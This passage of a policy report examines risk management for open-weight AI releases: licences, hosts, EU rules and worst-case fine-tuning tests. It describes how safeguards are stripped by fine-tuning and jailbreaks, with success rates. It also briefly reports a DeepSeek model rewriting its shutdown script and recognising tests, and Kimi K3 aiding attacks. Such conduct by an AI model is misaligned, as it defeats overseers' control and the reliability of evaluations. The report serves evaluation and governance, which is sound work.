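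Testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The two results give an estimated lag of four to seven months, down from a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. A long run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

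AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, though the simulated networks also had no active defenders. The comparison also doesn't show whether open models can match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, suggests that they hadn't yet done so. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without objecting.

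Estimates of the general gap between open and closed models vary with the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts it at 4 to 8 months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, even by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate. Sources also disagree about the trend. A writer for Interconnects who strongly supports open models thinks the gap is holding steady at about 6 months.

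A short gap between closed and open models strengthens the case for release, because withholding a model may only delay open access to similar capabilities by a few months. But AISI regards those months as time for defenders to fix their systems using the best closed models. The gap also depends on developers' decisions, and if each publishes because a rival soon will, they collectively reduce the time defenders have. A closed model with the same abilities is also a poor baseline for judging the risk added by published weights, because its host can monitor users and close their accounts.

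### Evaluation in proportion to the risk

Supporters of this view don't want every small model to go through the same tests as a frontier model. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) sets out the general principle that an evaluation has to provide enough information for its purpose, and that developers should be able to use the less burdensome of two equally effective evaluations. A translation model might need a brief check, while a model that finds software flaws might need much more testing.

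Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, apply the idea to published weights. They argue that existing evaluations, mostly designed for closed models, do not account for risk factors specific to open ones. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards they checked, and most met none.

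This weakens the marginal argument as developers currently use it. A company can't show that its release adds little risk if its evaluations leave out what makes open weights different. The argument may still be correct for most of the 37 families, because many of them may be far from the frontier, but most of their developers have not produced the evidence.

### When small additions accumulate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers publish models one after another, and each release raises the risk of serious cyberattacks by 5% over the level just before it. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the ten increases compound to a total rise of about 63%. If the developers had agreed never to go more than 10% above the starting level, the second release would have broken the agreement, because two 5% increases compound to 10.25%.

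Supporters can reply that the calculation assumes every release lets attackers do something new. An attacker who already has a good vulnerability finder gains little from a second one that is no better. This reply works for ten similar models, but not for a series in which each model is somewhat more capable than the last, as the leading open-weight models are.

Defences may also improve between releases. If better patching cut the risk by 5% after each release in the example, the total would end about 2% lower than it began. Analysts can account for this in step 5 of the framework by Kapoor and colleagues, but they have to anticipate how defences will develop. A developer that counts on better patching should later check whether patching improved.

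The most practical reply is to review the baseline periodically. A developer could compare each model both with the best one available today and with what was available on a fixed date. In the example, the tenth release would add 5% on the first comparison and the full 63% on the second. ISO/IEC 42001 gives an auditor some grounds to ask for both, because clause 6.1.2 requires repeated risk assessments to produce "comparable results". Results are hard to compare if every assessment uses a new baseline and nobody keeps the old one.

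However, a review can't withdraw the first nine models. It can only stop the tenth, whose developer could fairly object that the model adds no more risk than any of the others did. Another developer might release an eleventh anyway. Each company's management system covers only its own releases, so no company is responsible for the total risk.

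## Whether licences, hosts and downstream companies can take over the lost controls

A developer that publishes weights loses control of the copies, but someone else still controls each one. A hospital can log what its own copy does, and a hosting platform can delete a dangerous derivative. If those in control reliably did what the developer no longer can, the second view would be much weaker, and there would be less reason for the stricter limit on weights that the third view calls for. ISO/IEC 42001 has provisions for sharing responsibility between organisations, but they work best when the developer knows who the others are.

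### The third-party provisions

Annex A has three controls on relationships with outside parties. A.10.2 requires an organisation to allocate responsibilities in its AI system's life cycle among itself, partners, suppliers, customers and third parties. A.10.3 requires the organisation to have a process for ensuring that what it uses from suppliers fits its approach to responsible AI. A.10.4 requires that approach to take account of customers' expectations and needs.

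Two other provisions affect the same relationships. Control A.8.2 requires the organisation to give users the information they need. Clause 8.1 requires it to control externally provided products and services relevant to its management system.

The guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition assumes that the developer can identify these parties. It recommends documenting "all parties intervening in the AI system life cycle" and their roles (B.10.2), and it calls for customers' needs to appear in contracts or usage agreements (B.10.4). A host can do this easily, since every customer has an account and has accepted its terms. But anyone can download Z.AI's GLM-5.3 without asking for access. Its Hugging Face page lists 442,064 downloads, and Z.AI can't tell from that number who the parties are.

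Publication affects the provision of information to users least, because the guidance accepts a web page as a way of providing it (B.8.2). The developer should also check that users have access to the information, which is harder when they get the model from someone else's upload. B.10.4 also allows an organisation to treat a risk by telling its customer about it, "so that the customer can then treat the corresponding risks". In effect, the customer takes over a control the developer has lost, which works only if the customer wants to avoid the harm.

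### What an anonymous downloader is

The standard defines an interested party as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, or be affected by it, so someone who downloads the model surely qualifies. Clause 4.2 requires the developer to determine which interested parties are relevant and what they require, which it could do by category, without naming individuals. A note to clause 4.1 counts AI users among AI customers, so a person who runs the model is arguably a customer, even if they have not paid or signed anything. If they fine-tune the model, they also become an AI developer, and the original developer may never find out.

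A.10.2 doesn't explicitly require the other party to agree to its responsibilities, so an auditor might accept an allocation by category, such as a sentence in the model's documentation that makes whoever runs the model responsible for keeping logs. A careful company may follow that sentence, but the developer can't enforce it.

A gated download comes closer to a real agreement. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which documents a Swiss open model, describes a gate on Hugging Face that records each downloader's acceptance of an acceptable-use policy. However, the weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that this licence leaves no room for limits on downstream use, because it grants broad rights without requiring anyone to accept it. Someone who passed the gate could apparently upload the model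 elsewhere, where others could download it without accepting the policy.

Some Chinese developers use their licences to identify the largest commercial users. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review by Z.AI before selling access to the model. In its licence for Kimi K3, Moonshot AI asks American companies that host the model to sign commercial agreements, and some have done so, as Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* reports. One agreement can cover many users, because the company that signs it runs the model for all its customers. But neither arrangement identifies a person who runs the weights at home.

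### Whether use restrictions survive modification

Many developers do not try to restrict how their models are used. *Current Model Cards* found that 61.4% of the 500 top models it examined carry permissive licences, while 17.8% have custom licences that include a use policy. Google's Gemma models, another 3.4%, have a separate policy.

A use policy can reach later users only if each person who modifies the model passes it on. Gemma's terms require this, but *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that licences tend to become more permissive from one generation of a model family to the next.

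Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how quickly the restrictions disappear. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and worked out which models came from which. They then followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses, through up to ten successive modifications such as fine-tuning, compression or merging with another model.

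The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. At that rate, a share starting at 100% would fall to about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

Xu and colleagues also checked whether an outsider could tell from public records which terms apply. After one step, this was possible for only 38% of models. The share rose above half at some of the next few steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call seven steps the "governance horizon" because the share has dropped below 20% by then.

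The loss at the first step probably matters more than the seven-step horizon, because few users get a model that far from the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only 7% of downloads go to models that people have modified two or more times in succession.

Restrictions get lost because they sit in a licence file or on a web page, while fine-tuning changes and copies only the weights, so each uploader has to restate the terms. Xu and colleagues compared this with Python software packages, which list their dependencies in a form that other programs can read. Python licence terms weakened over the first two steps and then stayed roughly the same. The comparison is loose, because for Python they measured how strict licences were overall, whereas for models they looked for limits on harmful use.

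These results concern only visible restrictions. A restriction may still apply in law after it is removed from the page, though it is unclear how far it extends. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of Kurdish speech models, notes that no court has decided whether a fine-tuned model counts as a derivative under Creative Commons licences. People can also ignore restrictions that are visible. Xu and colleagues left out repositories with restricted access, so their results can't show whether gates like the one on Apertus help.

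Platforms could require better licence labels. Xu and colleagues simulated three rules for models with missing licence information. Two applied an ancestor's terms to these models, and neither changed the horizon when the platform enforced it on fewer than half of them. Many model families have no ancestor with clear terms to inherit.

The third rule also labelled those families as restricted by default. At 75% enforcement, it moved the horizon from seven steps to almost 20 on average. But this success rests partly on an assumption, because the default label gives an auditor an answer that has not been shown to be right.

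Wrong licence labels are already common. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 91,067 of them, about 39%, unknown terms early in the chain had become a definite licence further down. The paper recommends using a contract or a gated download to back any restriction that others must follow.

### Tracing a derivative to its source

When an uploader doesn't name the original model, researchers can sometimes identify it by fingerprinting, or comparing distinctive features of two models to see whether one descends from the other. A developer can also put a watermark in the weights before release to recognise later copies. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) applies fingerprinting to incomplete model records. A platform that knew a derivative's parent could compare the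 two licences and see whether the uploader had dropped the parent's restrictions.

Tse and colleagues report that people can defeat both techniques with some effort, though the techniques still make anonymous misuse harder. A more basic limit is that a fingerprint identifies the model's ancestor, not the person using it. Before tracing a model, an investigator also needs access to it or its outputs. A platform can scan the models people upload, but nobody can scan a copy on a private computer.

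Xu and colleagues would prefer the terms to accompany the model, for example in a licence record embedded in the weights or a register of derivatives that the platform keeps. They describe such tools as technically immature. Even with a perfect record, a user would only learn what the developer forbids.

### When the developer is the supplier

A hospital that runs a downloaded model to draft medical notes gains most of the controls the developer gave up. The developer is now a supplier under the hospital's own management system.

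The guidance on suppliers assumes a closer relationship than the hospital and the developer may have. It recommends that the hospital set requirements for the supplier, obtain adequate documentation from it and require it to correct faults (B.10.3). But the hospital may have no contract with the developer beyond a public licence, and the developer may not know that the hospital exists. In that case, the hospital can't require the developer to correct faults.

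Clause 8.1 still requires the hospital to control the product, and it can do this through its own copy. Its management system would have to cover at least four things:

- *Choosing the model.* The hospital decides who may approve a download and which sources they may use (B.9.2). It also has to check the licences of the weights and the code separately. In the Kurdish case, the code of the underlying speech system had a permissive licence, but its weights were for non-commercial use only.
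- *Testing it in place.* The hospital assesses the version it will run, including any fine-tuning of its own, and documents how the model fits into the larger system (B.10.3).
- *Watching its use.* It monitors performance, keeps event logs and makes sure staff use the model as intended (A.9.4).
- *Dealing with faults.* It follows the developer's notices and installs fixes, and has a plan to repair or replace the model itself if no fix comes.

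This is a lot of work for an organisation without an AI team. The hospital could instead pay a company to host the open-weight model, which would give it a supplier with a contract and a duty to answer its complaints. But it would give up some of the privacy and independence that make downloading attractive.

### Duties along the value chain

In July 2024, Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, proposed dividing duties for open models among model providers, who release the original weights; adapters, who modify them; hosting services; and application developers, who build products. Tse and colleagues conclude from this that each group needs its own internal procedures, because each can do different things and the model developer's procedures don't cover the others.

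A developer could use these four groups to allocate responsibilities, as A.10.2 requires. It might ask adapters to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, hosting services to remove dangerous derivatives, and application developers to keep logs. This is more useful than treating all downloaders alike, but it is still voluntary. Tse and colleagues also consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes.

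Hosting services have more power than licences or downstream companies, but how much depends on whether they distribute the model's files or run the model. A download platform such as Hugging Face or ModelScope can check who is downloading, require a label and remove a file, but it can't see what people do with the model afterwards. A company that runs the model for its customers restores all five lost controls over the version it serves.

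Tse and colleagues consider platforms and downstream companies the main remaining places for identity checks and monitoring. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that an American ban on a dangerous model could reach Hugging Face and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that ordinary companies would then avoid the model. The article concedes that a determined attacker could use offshore facilities, which American law can't easily reach.

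Governments can also give hosts a stronger reason to act by making them liable for the models they host. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Because that liability would depend on a model's country of origin, it would not cover a dangerous derivative of an American model.

### The EU rule on modifiers

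A law can assign responsibility to people who never agreed to accept it. The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July, someone who modifies such a model can become a provider too if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat a modification as an indicator of such a change if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* adds that fallback thresholds apply if the modifier can't know or estimate the original figure.

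One third of the original training compute is a high threshold. If the developer trained the original model for 90 days on a large cluster, a modifier would have to use the same cluster for more than 30 days to exceed it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and even then their duties are limited to the modification.

The threshold spares small companies a heavy burden, but it reflects the effort behind a modification better than the danger it creates. A person who removes a model's refusals in an afternoon stays far below the threshold, though the model may become much more dangerous. Slaughter and May describe the figure as indicative, so the Commission could perhaps still treat a modification below the threshold as significant if it greatly increased systemic risk. The FAQ supports this reading less, because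 it ties provider status specifically to the one-third figure.

For most derivatives, then, the rule creates no second provider, and the original developer often remains responsible for a model it no longer controls. When another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, the original developer keeps the duties for the model unless it has explicitly excluded that market, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains.

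A separate rule for high-risk AI systems has no such computing threshold. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a company whose modification results in a high-risk system may become that system's provider. This could apply to a firm that turned a general model into a tool for screening job applicants. The rule fits businesses that build on open weights, but the EU has postponed its high-risk rules, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

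A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 that fine-tunes a model is developing an AI system, whether or not it counts as a provider under EU law. Its risk and impact assessments have to cover its changes to the model. A note to clause 4.1 says that legal requirements can inform a company's role under the standard, but the EU's categories don't determine that role.

### Cooperative and hostile users

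The table returns to the five controls that separate a hosted model from a published one.

| Lost control | Who can take it over | With a cooperative user | Against a hostile user |
|---|---|---|---|
| See use | The company running the copy, or its host | Works if someone keeps the logs and reads them | Fails on the attacker's own machine |
| Filter requests | The company running the copy, or its host | Works, and the company can adapt filters to its own setting | The attacker leaves the filters out |
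| Close accounts | Hosts and gated download platforms | Works for a company's own staff and customers | Can block rented computers or a first download, but not a copy already taken |
| Force an update | Each company, for its own copies | Works once the company learns of the fix | The attacker keeps the old version |
| Withdraw the model | Each company for its own copies; platforms for new downloads | Works one copy at a time | Existing copies remain |

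The cooperative column depends on competence as well as goodwill. A small firm may want to install every fix but miss the notice, especially if it uses a derivative whose page doesn't name the original model. Better labels and fingerprints would help such a firm, because it has no reason to hide what it is running.

How well these controls work also depends on the hostile user. A platform that takes down versions of a model that lack safeguards hinders people who can't remove the safeguards themselves, and a cloud company can check the identity of anyone who rents its hardware to run the largest models. Neither measure would stop a well-resourced group with its own computers.

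A developer can therefore count on others for part of its risk treatment if it has evidence that they have taken on the work. A signed agreement with a company hosting the model would be good evidence, but a licence clause would be weak evidence, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that many users of derivatives will never see it. An auditor could ask the developer who now holds each of the five controls and how it knows. If whoever downloads the model holds a control, the developer should estimate the residual risk of deliberate misuse as if nobody held it.

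## Whether tests before release can predict what modified weights can do

If nobody can be counted on to stop deliberate misuse, the developer has to estimate before publishing the weights how much harm that misuse could do. A manager who accepts the residual risk under clause 6.1.3 relies on this estimate, and so does a committee applying a stricter rule for weights. But people may modify the model before misusing it, so the estimate has to cover versions that don't exist yet.

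The best a developer can do is attack its own model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025. Such a test gives a useful estimate of what an attacker with a stated budget and current methods could make the model do, but it doesn't give an upper bound on what the same weights might do two years later.

### Refusing and being unable

Verification under control A.6.2.4 compares a system with criteria the organisation has specified, usually for its intended use. A model that refuses every dangerous request would pass. That result means little once the weights are published, because the model may still be able to help with those requests if someone modifies it to stop refusing.

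One of OpenAI's biology tests has long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score roughly 20% on it. The released gpt-oss-120b scored about 0% because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had trained to be as dangerous as possible scored above the experts. Some of the increase came from the new training, and some came from the model no longer refusing.

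In a worst-case test, the testers decide what skills, money and data an attacker would have, then try to get as much out of the model as that attacker could. The result shows only the least the model can do. If the testers fail to produce an ability, the model may lack it, or they may have missed a method that works.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Wallace, Watkins and three colleagues, all at OpenAI, describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They objected that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated harm by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, even though a determined attacker would fine-tune it.

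OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks three categories of capability. The team tested two of them, biology and cybersecurity. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far below the level OpenAI calls High, and a little more training was unlikely to bring it to that level. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

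Their imagined attacker has technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialised data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $4 million, so the attacker could spend about as much modifying the model as OpenAI spent training it.

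The team first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its general ability. For biology, they then trained it on specialist material and web browsing. Because it was furthest behind experts at debugging laboratory protocols, they added protocols with deliberate mistakes for it to find. For cybersecurity, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

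OpenAI compared the modified gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse biology questions. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a modified gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would presumably be below High as well. That inference depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly.

### The scores

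| Test | Human experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20%; the model scored higher | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 80%; the model scored lower | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | 54%; the model scored lower | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
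| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4%; the model scored lower | Lower | Significantly above all three |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | Not used as the main comparison | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional hacking challenges | No baseline | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Five simulated networks | No baseline | Both 0% without hints | Not compared |

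The one-point lead over o3 deserves little weight. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version of gpt-oss, and OpenAI's model card, which reports results for the release version, puts o3 ahead on that test too. The expert figures also depend on how OpenAI combined the experts' answers. On practical laboratory knowledge, every model OpenAI tested scored below the experts' most common answers (80%) but above the individual expert at the 80th percentile (63%).

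In cybersecurity, the improvement from the extra training on professional challenges was within the margin of error. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches. These are general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, and few had much to do with hacking. Other methods of improving the model's performance added no more than four percentage points.

An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own machines might be able to make that many attempts, but an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

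### How the result informed the release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either category. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release the model, along with threat models and available safeguards.

OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. At first it mainly compared the model with DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than R1-0528. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI concluded from its own follow-up tests that gpt-oss no longer advanced the state of the art significantly. The same scores would have been somewhat less reassuring if other companies had not released those models during the testing.

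Outside reviewers improved the test. OpenAI showed its methods to SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and the AI evaluation organisation METR, and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. METR (2025) made 17 of the 22, one of which led OpenAI to add the training data on faulty protocols. OpenAI counts nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight.

METR's narrow review did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and its recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account. When METR asked what results would count as High, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. The test thus applied before the weights were published and covered modified weights, but outsiders can't check whether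 OpenAI fixed the thresholds in advance.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned their own model, gpt-oss, but not its rivals, so they probably overestimated how much it added to the open-weight models of the time. That makes their finding of a small marginal risk more credible. The study's other conclusion is open to the opposite error.

The claim that the model stayed below High has no such margin for error. The training sets were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The testers used simple tools and didn't try to restore the hazardous knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out before training. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work. Each of these limitations could have made the model look less dangerous than it was. OpenAI also had an interest in a result that allowed it to publish.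 However, its researchers used the company's best training methods, which few attackers in 2025 could have matched.

METR points out a case that the original test's threat model left out. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights. An attacker could then start from a much more capable model without paying for the retraining. The test would not have covered this because its threat model included only one attacker with one budget.

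### Whether safeguards survive tampering

Tests of the released version would better predict what modified weights can do if safeguards could survive fine-tuning. The most promising results come from removing dangerous material before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted fine-tuning on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of text). Safeguards added after training failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

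OpenAI tried a lighter version of this approach, with less encouraging results. It reused an existing filter for hazardous material, which roughly halved the amount of some biology data. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. A developer that reports having "filtered the training data" may therefore have reduced the model's hazardous capabilities a lot or hardly at all, and only a fine-tuning test can show which.

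Filtering also probably works better for biology than for hacking. A model can be a good general assistant without detailed knowledge of pathogens, but much of what it needs to attack software is ordinary programming skill. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were far smaller than today's leading ones.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied another kind of safeguard, which tries to make a finished model forget harmful knowledge. They tried five attacks that used only prompts and six tampering attacks, which altered the model's weights or internal activity. Fine-tuning undid the best forgetting methods within 16 steps. The success of the tampering attacks gave a conservative estimate of how well new prompt-based attacks would do. A developer can therefore learn something about a hosted model by tampering with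 it, but a few failed prompts are poor evidence of what published weights can do once modified.

Developers who cannot afford OpenAI's experiment can use *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), free software that measures a model's dangerous capabilities with and without its safeguards. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters, the gap between the two measurements grew with model size. Two models with identical refusal rates can therefore pose very different risks once the refusals are removed. The toolkit gives a smaller developer a reasonable minimum test, but removing safeguards only uncovers abilities a model already has, whereas OpenAI's testers also tried to add new ones.

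Tests of a safeguard's durability can mislead. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined safeguards whose inventors had reported that they withstood fine-tuning. Small changes to the test, such as shuffling the training examples differently, were enough to make a safeguard fail. Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend that researchers limit their claims to a precisely defined attacker. An auditor who reads that a safeguard "resists fine-tuning" should ask how many attacks the developer tried, with what budget, and whether anyone who hadn't built the safeguard also tried to break it.

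### Assessments of published models

Outsiders have tested several Chinese models whose weights are already public. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on an evaluation of GLM-5.2 by the non-profit SaferAI. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied Z.AI's successor to that model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the safety research organisation FAR.AI in *Security Stress Test*. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers a later version of the DeepSeek model.

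| Assessor and model | Design | Main result | Assessor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, GLM-5.2 | Offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks | The model refused none | Its head argues against publishing dangerous capabilities |
| FAR.AI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Prompts through the official API | The model refused 100% of direct requests, but attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time | Finding such weaknesses is part of its work |
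| Anthropic, GLM-5.3 | Hacking tests in isolation, and simple attacks on the safeguards | Attacks succeeded 64–100% of the time | It sells competing closed models |
| Concordia AI, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | API tests with and without extra guardrails | Adaptive attacks cut safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 | DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work |

FAR.AI's result is the clearest evidence against relying on refusal rates. A developer that tested only direct requests would have reported a perfect score for a model whose safeguards low-skilled attackers could bypass almost every time. One of the attacks had been public since the previous DeepSeek model and still worked unchanged. Struppek and colleagues found that the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while under attack, so the attacker lost little by not fine-tuning it.

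Closed models have similar weaknesses. According to The Next Web, FAR.AI found hundreds of ways past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, those companies can fix the models they host. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2's safeguards also used only prompts.

SaferAI wanted to compare GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7, but Claude refused so often that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking test. OpenAI had access to a version of o3 that didn't refuse, but outsiders rarely have such access to a closed model. They can measure what an open-weight model would do for an attacker, but they may lack a fair closed-model result to compare it with.

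Anthropic tested capability as well as safeguards. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, did so in 56. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, a tiny fraction of the budget OpenAI assumed for its hypothetical attacker.

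Anthropic has an interest in these results, because it competes with Z.AI and had decided not to publish a similar model. But others with no such stake also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found the model's ability to write attack code more than twice that of its predecessor. Neither result confirms or contradicts Anthropic's figures for how easily attackers get past the safeguards.

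Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, replied that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.AI released the weights. Donweb's blog reports that he thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. A capability test doesn't measure how often people will use the capability. But a month is a short time to judge by, and victims of an attack seldom learn which model the attacker used.

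Concordia AI's assessment is the most useful for separating the model from the service around it. The provider's guardrails improved resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the area, and someone who downloads the weights gets none of that improvement. But Concordia AI also found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models in all five areas it tested. The model could help people find and exploit flaws, for example, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Its weak safeguards may therefore add little marginal risk.

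DeepSeek paid Concordia AI a fee agreed in advance for the assessment but had no say in its design or findings. The greater limitation is that Concordia AI worked only through an API, so it tested the model without guardrails but not with altered weights. DeepSeek's own rule for testing weights also appears not to cover altered weights. The model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, including on the test in which it rewrote its shutdown script, so Concordia AI advises caution with those results. A model's behaviour in a test it recognises may not reliably predict its behaviour elsewhere.

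### What a test before release can bound

A good worst-case test can show, for example, that in December 2026 skilled testers with $2 million of computing and the best methods they knew could not get the model to complete more than 40 of 100 hacking tasks. A manager can compare that result with a limit, and it rules out a higher score for most attackers who would try in the first few months. The developer should report the date and budget as part of the result.

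Later training can quickly make test results obsolete. GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.AI attributes all its gains to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 less than two months after releasing GLM-5.2, and the score on Anthropic's second set of hacking tasks rose from zero to 4% between the two models. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of the long attack scenarios, often starting an attack but failing to complete it.

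If Z.AI had repeated OpenAI's experiment on GLM-5.2 in June and found, as OpenAI did, that some extra hacking practice made little difference, the finding could have been accurate and still have badly underestimated what the same base model would do in August. Few attackers have Z.AI's staff and computers, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI aimed some of the training at security, but a state could do the same. OpenAI's testers had also found that gpt-oss failed mainly because it handled long tasks poorly, and developers are working hard to improve this for ordinary reasons.

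New tools can raise a model's score without any change to its weights. According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in their biology model came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Anyone who kept the old weights could later add a better search tool, or a program that divides a long task among several copies of the model. Testers can use the best tools available before release, but they can't try tools that haven't been built yet.

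Attackers can also combine models. The security firms that roughly matched Claude Mythos ran older open-weight models in parallel, and an attacker might use one model to plan and another to write code. Someone could also split a harmful job into harmless-looking parts and give the hardest parts to a closed model without revealing the whole job. A developer can test its model together with the strongest models now available, but not with models that don't exist yet.

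Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 only six to seven months behind the best closed models, so today's closed models give a rough idea of what future open-weight models will be able to do. This forecast doesn't cover weights already published, but the methods behind the improvement often spread, and some will work on older models too.

Since the test can't cover these changes, the developer has to leave room for them in its limit. It could at least base that margin on experience. Every six months, it could retest its published models with the latest tools and training methods and compare the scores with its pre-release estimates. If its earlier models had typically gained 15 tasks out of 100 in their first year, a margin of 5 tasks for the next one would be hard to defend. The results would come too late to inform the release of the models tested,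 and a new kind of improvement could still produce larger gains than any seen before.

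## Who sets the acceptable risk and who can stop a release

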